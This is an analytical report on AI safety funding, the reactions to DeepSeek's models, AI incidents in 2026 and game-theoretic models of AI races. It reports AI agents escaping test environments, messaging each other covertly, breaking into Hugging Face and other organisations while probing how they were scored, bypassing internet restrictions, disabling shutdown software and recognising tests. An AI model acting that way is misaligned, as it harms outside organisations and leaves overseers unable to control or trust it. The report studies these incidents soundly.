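#### Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. On 6 February 2025, 17 days after R1's release, it invited researchers to apply for a share of about $40 million, and said it could spend considerably more if it received enough good applications. The call covered 21 research areas, including detecting deception by models and understanding their internal workings.

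Open Philanthropy's call was probably not a reaction to R1, since a funder could hardly choose and describe 21 research areas in 17 days. Open Philanthropy also did not present it as a response to DeepSeek. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced $10 million for 27 projects the same month, and it too must have started selecting them before R1's release. Both announcements are better evidence that philanthropic funding was already growing than that funders were responding to R1.

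The size of that growth is uncertain. Informal tallies by people in the field put philanthropic grants for AI safety at around $100 million in 2024. If that is roughly right, Open Philanthropy's $40 million call alone equaled about two fifths of a year's grants. But some of that money replaced grants that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway, so adding the full amount to the 2024 figure would overstate the growth. There is no comparable total for 2025 or 2026.

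#### Government grants

Britain had the largest programme of the governments discussed here. It funded the AI Security Institute, and ARIA had begun spending £59 million before R1's release on mathematical methods for guaranteeing that AI systems are safe. The Alignment Project added a smaller sum for outside researchers, offering grants of up to £1 million and free computing from Amazon's cloud division. Its partners included the Canadian government, Schmidt Sciences and Anthropic.

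In February 2026 the fund grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute announced its first 60 projects. British ministers justified the fund by pointing to the growing abilities of AI systems in general. R1 may have been one of the advances they had in mind, but they did not single it out. The much smaller American institute took on more tasks after R1 without a clear increase in funding.

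#### Company spending

Spending inside the companies is probably the largest category and the hardest to measure. OpenAI made the most concrete promise in July 2023, when it said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team responsible did not receive that share. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, eight months before R1 was released, so R1 cannot explain why the company failed to keep its promise.

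None of the leading American laboratories publishes a safety budget that outsiders could compare from year to year, so nobody can check whether any of them spends a third of its research money on safety, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked in 2023. Even an honest company would find that share hard to calculate. The last stage of R1's training, for example, rewarded both helpful and safe answers, so a company could count its cost as safety spending or as other research spending. Staff numbers would be easier to audit. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Its February 2026 policy did not include such a commitment.

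Funding for outside safety research remained tiny next to spending on new computing capacity. In 2025, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon together spent $40 million, the amount in Open Philanthropy's call, about every 55 minutes. The gap would have been nearly as large without R1, since most of the spending was already planned. Still, none of the funding programmes in the table cited R1 as a reason to spend more on safety, while Altman responded within a week of its launch by promising faster releases.

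## New Chinese models and AI incidents in 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April 2026. Like R1, it was cheap and anyone could download it. Mint's opinion article *India must aim higher* notes that DeepSeek priced the larger version, V4 Pro, below the leading models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and that V4 runs on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Technology shares had fallen after R1's release in January 2025, and people might have expected V4 to cause another fall.

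### Why DeepSeek V4 caused less alarm

Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who had doubted that Huawei could catch up with Nvidia, called the reaction to V4 "more muted" this time. In Homeland Security News Wire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, he pointed to DeepSeek's own technical paper, which put V4 "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models. McGuire concluded that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. But people who doubt the controls could also cite V4, because it ran on Chinese chips and McGuire thought it was probably the best open-weight model available.

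The gap cannot be the whole explanation, because R1 was behind too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out in January 2025 that OpenAI had already shown o3, a much stronger model than the o1 that DeepSeek had matched. But the public could not yet use o3, so R1 equalled the best reasoning model people could try, while V4 trailed products already on sale.

Investors also had less reason to fear a glut of chips. The biggest American buyers had kept raising their spending after R1. Mint reports that in the week of V4's release, Anthropic's customers were reaching their usage limits faster than expected, and OpenAI had cut back its video service Sora to free computing power for its core services. I infer from the timing that this shortage made a cheap model less worrying to Nvidia's shareholders, but they may instead have expected V4, since people had been waiting for it for months.

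V4 was barely a capability shock as defined here, because by April 2026 most people who followed AI already believed that a Chinese company could build a good, cheap reasoning model.

American officials were already focused on how Chinese companies got their results. The White House had issued its memo on distillation the day before V4 came out, and many people took it as aimed at DeepSeek. *Security Stress Test*, by safety researchers at FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro and called its safeguards brittle. It also pointed out that a developer cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and called Chinese AI a "serious and growing threat" to American national security.

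### Kimi K3 and the dispute over open weights

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was a bigger surprise. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. Within a day it replaced Fable 5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, at the top of a closely watched ranking for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) says no Chinese model had led that ranking before.

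The political response went further than in January 2025, when American leaders talked mostly about helping their own companies win. Semafor reported that by late July the United States was threatening sanctions against Chinese AI companies and China was promising to retaliate. Washington was also considering restricting the models themselves. The White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national security grounds and leave the rest alone, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

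American companies disagreed publicly about regulating open-weight models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia were among those that signed an open letter opposing it, and OpenAI joined later. Most signatories had a commercial interest in open models; Microsoft and Google, for instance, sell access to them through their cloud services. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models, whose low prices were putting pressure on both companies.

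Anthropic did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei's explanation that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weight models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. These statements don't contradict the report about lobbying if Anthropic specifically wanted limits on Chinese models.

Amodei said he worried most that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression. He also warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models whose goals differ from those of their developers. His essay on R1 had dealt mostly with the first worry. By July 2026 he was presenting rivalry and safety together, and he recommended tighter chip controls and a ban on large-scale distillation. These measures would slow Chinese developers but would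 not require anyone to test a model.

Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server a model runs on, rather than on who made the model. That is true of the safety of users' data, but not of the risk that people may misuse a capable model after removing its safeguards.

The evidence on how dangerous K3 itself was was mixed. The Decoder reported that it scored far behind leading Western models on cybersecurity tests. But Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that K3 broke out of the testing environment when the UK AI Security Institute examined it. Unlike some American models that summer, it did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

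### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the same month as V4. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair systems and people who break into them. METR, the testing organisation that had complained of short access to o3, estimated that Mythos could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR's tests are unreliable beyond that length, so the true figure could have been higher.

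Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive security work, so that they could find and repair weaknesses first. This is a safety response by the measures used here, because the company gave up sales to give defenders time. Ding and Anderson report that other American companies were also restricting access to their most capable systems for cyber work.

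McGuire saw the same model as a competitive advantage. He cited Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as evidence that the American lead might be growing, since American companies were using AI to speed up their own research. The two readings are compatible, because a model can be too dangerous to sell to everyone and still reassure people who worry about China.

Speakers at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing warned that models such as Mythos left China more exposed to attack than ever, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸開源AI拓展海外市場 北京憂「數據投毒」等風險*, which relays a *New York Times* report. But Clubic's *Craintes sur l'IA* reports that as late as early autumn, Chinese officials accused Anthropic of spreading alarm to push Chinese companies out of the competition.

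### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the day Moonshot released K3. Four days later OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. OpenAI had been testing their cyber abilities, and they had left the test environment.

OpenAI, METR and the safety research group Redwood published reports on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. This resembles the reward hacking that DeepSeek described in R1's training, though this attempt harmed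 an outside company.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations since April during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government portal.

These incidents showed that a leading company's own safety testing could harm other people before it released anything. Framing AI as a race does little to explain this kind of danger, because the agents belonged to an American company at or near the front, and the damage had nothing to do with coming second to China. Ding and Anderson report that the incidents alarmed researchers and government leaders, who called for stricter screening and more secure places to run tests.

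### Pauses and calls for a slower pace

Both companies then paused some of their training. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause of several weeks in the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning.

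OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September the company had also paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the decision with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, the reason was the behaviour of OpenAI's own systems. A few days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

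| Month in 2026 | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General release of Mythos Preview |
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of cyber abilities, and riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models |
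| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next models, from November to January |

The August entry for Anthropic is hard to count because the company halted outside tests as a precaution. More testing normally improves safety, but by that summer a badly isolated test had become a hazard.

#### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow down. He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Then they would agree on the pace of development, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Altman agreed that the industry should slow and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg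 implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Embedded evaluators could solve part of the problem that testers of o3 described in 2025. An evaluator inside the company can see a model during training, rather than depending on a few days of access just before release. How much this helps depends on details such as whether evaluators may publish their findings and whether the company must wait for their answer.

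#### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic announced its largest reassignment of staff on 30 November. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects. The company also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough.

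Amodei was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help develop a stronger one, and Amodei wanted a law to extend the wait to 60–90 days. OpenAI made its own announcement the same day, according to 程 (2026) in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and had confirmed on 18 November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards.

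These steps count as increases in safety resources by the measures set out at the start, and no company's response to R1 came close to them. Transferring 100 engineers changes staffing, and a six-week delay costs a company far more than a speech. The cause is also clearer than for most decisions after R1, because OpenAI and Anthropic named the danger when they announced the steps. Outsiders still have to rely on the companies for the numbers, and one delayed training run is little evidence of what either company will spend on safety next year.

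The November delay is surprising because Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause in February, on the grounds that competitors might continue. OpenAI was still close behind in November, so the revised policy allowed Anthropic to continue, but it slowed down anyway. OpenAI was slowing too, which may have made the decision easier. Anthropic could also afford to wait, having raised a great deal of money two weeks earlier in what Entrepreneur calls the largest stock market listing in history.

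### Washington's response

By 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, President Trump had rejected new guardrails for AI. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

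He made that vow on 29 September, the day he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to keep internal controls on their systems, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, NDTV Profit reported. By contrast, Biden's 2023 order had required companies to report their test results.

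The accord could still lead to more safety work if auditors get real access. It created no public budget or legal duty, so its effect depends on the companies. Several had already promised more, including Anthropic and OpenAI in their commitments on embedded evaluators.

Competition with China was one of Trump's reasons for avoiding binding rules. He has repeatedly warned that broad international governance could hold the United States back in a race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News. He also raised an economic objection that did not depend on China. In November he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

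Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a clear example of race framing on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" and that its best defence was for American laboratories to remain at the frontier. He said that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, using the administration's term for AI, "SI", short for super intelligence. His claim had some basis, since CrowdStrike, an American security company, had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. But he left out the year's best-documented attacks, which American systems had carried out by themselves. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face four months earlier, and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations.

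### Talks between the United States and China

Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the first two meetings were largely about trade but also produced an agreement to communicate better about the risks of AI.

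At the September meeting, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The American account called this a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Two months later, officials were still working out the details of the incident channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

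A channel like this would have been useful that summer. If a company's agents break into computers in another country, the government there may suspect a deliberate attack by a state, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. However, the channel would not make such an accident less likely, and it works only if officials learn promptly what their own companies' systems have done. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to identify its own agents.

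#### The Shenzhen meeting

The leaders met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told the summit the same day that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). After returning home, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but did not say what they were.

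Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Catherine Thorbecke, a technology columnist, called this the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's official account of the meeting had a single line on AI and did not mention the military point.

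No American law backs the understanding either. Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to keep human judgement in military decisions that involve AI, but Congress had not passed them. In September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for a new command for autonomous warfare. Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race, and told CNBC that the military question had "nothing to do with competition". That distinction is useful to diplomats because it lets rivals discuss accidents without settling who should be ahead, but it also keeps the talks away from the pace of development, which Amodei had asked governments to take up.

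### What Chinese companies published about safety

Until autumn 2026, outsiders knew very little about how Chinese developers tested their models. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* called this potentially irresponsible and argued that it would strengthen the American case for racing and for chip controls. But DeepSeek may have done more testing than it disclosed, since the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* had reported in September 2025 that the company ran internal tests for the most serious dangers and did not publish the results.

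The research company SemiAnalysis later examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, looking for a specific safety result for each one. It found results for 31 models, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had them by the day of release, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). SemiAnalysis did not count general statements about safe training or results for a different size of the same model. The figure therefore measures what companies published, not how much they tested. 世界新聞網's *路透：中國AI開發商僅對3.6%已發表模型公布安全測試* adds that no major Chinese developer had published results on cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model.

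#### Fangcun's tests of DeepSeek

In October, Fangcun AI, a Beijing company whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published results from 34 tests on agents powered by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that DeepSeek gave Fangcun AI no money, free computing or special access.

In one test, the agent received a warning that software was about to shut it down. It disabled the software in 39 per cent of runs, but in only 2 per cent when its instructions explicitly said to allow the shutdown. The large drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had no fixed tendency to resist shutdown. Fangcun's researchers interpreted the result the same way, writing that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". In another test, the agent stopped a different agent's program to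 free memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, traced such behaviour to reinforcement learning, the method R1 had made widely available. A model trained this way can discover strategies its developers never thought of. Dong explained in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that this counts as skill in a game with clear rules, but in real work the same strategy may cross a limit people set. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than earlier V4 models in several respects, but warned that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in ordinary use could be worse.

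#### Tencent and other companies

In early November, Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of the most serious risks. Thorbecke says no other major Chinese AI company had done this. Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American company, carried out the evaluations before Tencent released the model's weights.

DeepSeek then paid Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, to assess the August version of V4 Pro. Concordia published its report on 25 November. DeepSeek agreed in advance not to review, change or block the findings, according to Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación*. Concordia found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but that it resisted shutdown in some tests. The model was considerably safer than the April version, whose safeguards FAR.AI had called brittle,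 but Concordia warned that a skilled attacker could still get around the improvements. Báo Mới's *DeepSeek lo ngại nguy cơ mất kiểm soát mô hình AI* reports that Concordia also has cooperation agreements with Huawei and the developer MiniMax.

Tencent removed some cyber functions from Hy4, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.AI warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba went furthest by not publishing the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model.

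### When DeepSeek would withhold a model

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, in which it explained for the first time when it would refuse to release a model's weights. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek rates each new model separately in all four areas by comparing it with existing models.

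| Level | Model's rating in one area of risk | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies offer only through their own services | After an analysis of how close the risk comes to a "red line", strict safeguards, and approval by an internal ethics committee |
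| L3 | At least equal to those frontier models | Only if the analysis finds a safety margin below the red line and DeepSeek records it |

At L2, DeepSeek must also prioritize safeguards that keep working after people download the model, and consider releasing it in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek will not release the model.

One rule in DeepSeek's new policy addresses R1's main weakness. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that, before publishing any model, DeepSeek will test it without the filters that protect users of its own service. It will publish a summary of the results with the model. R1 gave unsafe answers about three times as often without its filter, and DeepSeek published that result only after R1's release.

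The policy also separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so gets a different assessment from one that deceives them readily. This makes sense for a model on DeepSeek's own servers, but it is less reassuring for open weights, because a user can retrain the model and change its tendencies.

The levels are also weak because they are relative, as is OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals. If another company publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next release can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek does record how much a model adds to the existing danger and how these additions accumulate, which could limit the problem.

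L3 may not matter for some time. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier in April, so its models would mostly fall into L1 and L2. L2 covers any release that sets a new record for open-weight models, and DeepSeek's V4 probably set one. The stricter rules would therefore have applied to V4 in any area where it was also the most dangerous open model.

The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. So DeepSeek's own employees decide whether DeepSeek may publish. 程 questions how the company will measure its safety margins, and 刘 doubts that voluntary promises will hold once they conflict with commercial interests. The same doubts apply to Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, partly because they let outsiders check how a model behaves.

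### Danger, regulation and foreign pressure

The danger was real enough by autumn to explain some of what Chinese companies did. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm", first in cyberattacks and soon in biology. CrowdStrike had just connected a DeepSeek model with attacks in 14 countries. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI, said that recursive self-improvement would require international cooperation. Thorbecke reports that a safety laboratory in Shanghai tested five leading open-weight models and found measurable early components of loss of control.

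The Chinese government was moving in the same direction, and its announcements match the companies' steps more closely. On 14 September a national standards committee under the country's internet regulator published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that models may acquire access or resources without permission, deceive evaluators and hide what they can do. In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. In early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. Officials have also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use.

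The models with reduced cyber abilities came out after the ministry's proposal. Companies that expected an export ban on such abilities had an obvious reason to remove them, whatever they thought of the danger. The timing is much weaker evidence that Z.AI was responding to the expected ban, because it had warned organisations about their vulnerabilities in August.

The export proposal could also restrict the use abroad of any language model that officials consider "world-leading". Charles Li, an analyst at the security research company TeamT5, thinks Beijing increasingly regards such models as strategic assets. A government that wanted to race would have reason to keep its companies' best models at home, so the proposal could serve rivalry as well as safety. Alibaba's decision to keep its weights private could also reflect either motive, or the fact that closed models are easier to charge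 for.

Beijing also has older motives for control. The *New York Times* reported that officials worry about open models evading censorship, or giving "politically subversive" answers after someone has tampered with their data. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment expects Beijing to stop companies from freely publishing models that prove truly dangerous.

Foreign pressure is the hardest influence to trace. From July, American officials threatened sanctions and bans over chips, distillation and national security. Published tests might help a Chinese company respond, but a system card would not settle any of these concerns. European rules may have had more effect on DeepSeek's document. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists almost the same four dangers and also calls them "systemic risks". A company that wants customers in Europe has a reason to adopt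 that vocabulary, though similar lists now appear in many safety policies.

In the week DeepSeek published its policy, however, two Chinese government advisers rejected the calls from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said development came first and that the country should restrict only systems able to change their own goals or exceed the limits of their design. Gong Ke, who runs a state-linked research institute, compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not prevented innovation.

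Thorbecke thinks the new Chinese safety work undermines what she calls the "but-China" argument, that the United States cannot slow down because China will not. The work counters the claim that Chinese companies ignore safety, which Transformer had found hard to rebut a year earlier. But it doesn't show that China would slow down, and Americans who oppose a slowdown could quote Gao to argue that it would not.

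## Why some shocks raise safety spending and others speed up racing

A week after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its training. Altman ran OpenAI both times, and both events changed what people believed about AI within weeks. Economic models of races explain the first response better than the second, and political theory helps explain both.

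### How a shrinking lead reduces safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. In the version closest to R1's case, every team knows how capable the others are, and three quantities determine how careful the winner is:

- **The lead, Δ**, is the difference in capability between the best team and the second best.
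- **The safety level, s**, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). It is also the probability that the winner's AI succeeds. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster.
- **The enmity, e**, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

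Armstrong and colleagues state the result without the algebra, which is short. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team is less capable by Δ, so it can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just below that, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what the attempt is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the second team then gets 1 − e. Cutting corners to overtake therefore pays only if

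$$s - \Delta > s(1 - e)$$

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The most careful the leader can be without tempting the second team to overtake is s = Δ/e. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can afford total safety.

| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

In the first row, overtaking is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 to the second team and accepting defeat is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it gains nothing by lowering its safety level to win. If the lead shrinks to 0.1 while the leader stays at 0.8, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.7, which is worth much more to it than the 0.4 from accepting defeat. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.2, at which point the second team again gains nothing by overtaking.

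R1 could have made the American lead look smaller by showing that a Chinese company was closer to the best American ones than most people thought. Race framing could increase enmity. Someone who believes, as Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote, that the survival of the free world is at stake will accept more risk to avoid losing. The lead is the same in the first and third rows, but safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because enmity is higher in the third.

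In the race model, the leader's safety depends on how close its nearest rival is. OpenAI already had Google close behind it in January 2025, and R1 narrowed the gap between the United States and China much more than the gap between OpenAI and its closest competitor. R1 therefore has a large effect in the race model only if the teams are countries, which is the assumption behind race framing.

The enmity in the formula is also the second team's, because that team decides whether to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues obscure this by giving every team the same enmity. If enmities differ, the leader's hostility does not affect the result. American talk of a race would then make American developers less careful only if Chinese developers came to fear an American victory more, or if Americans believed they were behind. Rendall and colleagues worry about the first possibility, and the Sputnik comparison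 encouraged the belief that Americans were behind.

#### What rivals know about each other

DeepSeek published R1's test scores, method and parameters, so its rivals learned a great deal about its abilities. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that such knowledge can be dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when the enmity is 0.5 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

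| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when teams don't know their position in the race, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has less reason to take risks. Adding teams makes disaster more likely in every row of the table, partly because the top two teams are then usually closer together.

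*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model of states competing for a dangerous military technology, has a more mixed result. Revealing rivals' capabilities can raise or lower risk, and states that discover they are far apart compete less. On that account, R1 was provocative because it showed that DeepSeek was close to its rivals. The muted reaction to DeepSeek V4, which trailed the best models, fits this explanation better.

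*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe, and its results also depend on the combination of hostility and capability. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is not very capable, the weaker state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### How news of danger can slow a race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team knows from the start how risky it is to skip precautions, so no team can discover halfway through that the technology is more dangerous than it thought, the way OpenAI did from the Hugging Face attack. The teams also choose their safety level once and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications, such as exact knowledge of capabilities and equal enmity between all teams.

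A simple game in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) shows why news of danger could matter. It sets out how supporters of racing see the choice facing two countries. The numbers are the first country's payoffs, and the second country faces the same choice.

| First country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

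Suppose both countries then learn that racing by either one creates a danger that lowers each one's payoff by 1.5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the 1.5 is purely illustrative.

| First country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −1.5 |
| Race | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A country's best response to a racing rival is still to race, but if the rival holds back, the country now does better to hold back too. Either pattern can last, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do. This result depends on the assumption that both countries share the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes the same assumption about superintelligence, because losing control of it would threaten both the developer and its rival. In that model, the shared loss can exceed the value of winning safely.

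*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a fuller version with two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading model gets ahead of that research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The companies race if that risk is low. If it is high, constant racing is no longer stable and they slow down. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, as in the second version of the game.

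To illustrate what "high" might mean, suppose racing raises both companies' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the speed of racing. If both companies go no faster than safety research, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year with no risk of disaster. A constant risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year outweighs the extra growth from racing, so both do better by going slowly together. Even then, one company might profit by pulling ahead alone, so restraint can still break down.

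Fudenberg and Koh fix the risk in advance and assume that both companies know it. Using their result to explain a shock means also assuming that a company that raises its estimate of the danger will behave like one in the riskier version of the game. The pauses after Hugging Face fit this reading. So does Altman's quick agreement with Dario Amodei in September, since in the middle range a company slows down more readily if it expects its rival to do the same. But Fudenberg and Koh finished the paper on 24 September 2026 and begin it with Amodei's call to slow down, so its fit with that month's events is not a successful prediction.

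They also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about openness. If companies can hide new abilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain, because one company can build a large lead before the other reacts. The disagreement comes mostly from how often the competitors make choices in each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much to gamble. Companies that meet repeatedly can use it to check that a rival is keeping its word. Publishing R1 may therefore have encouraged racing, while the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in 2026 could make a joint slowdown easier to maintain.

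#### An experiment with falling behind

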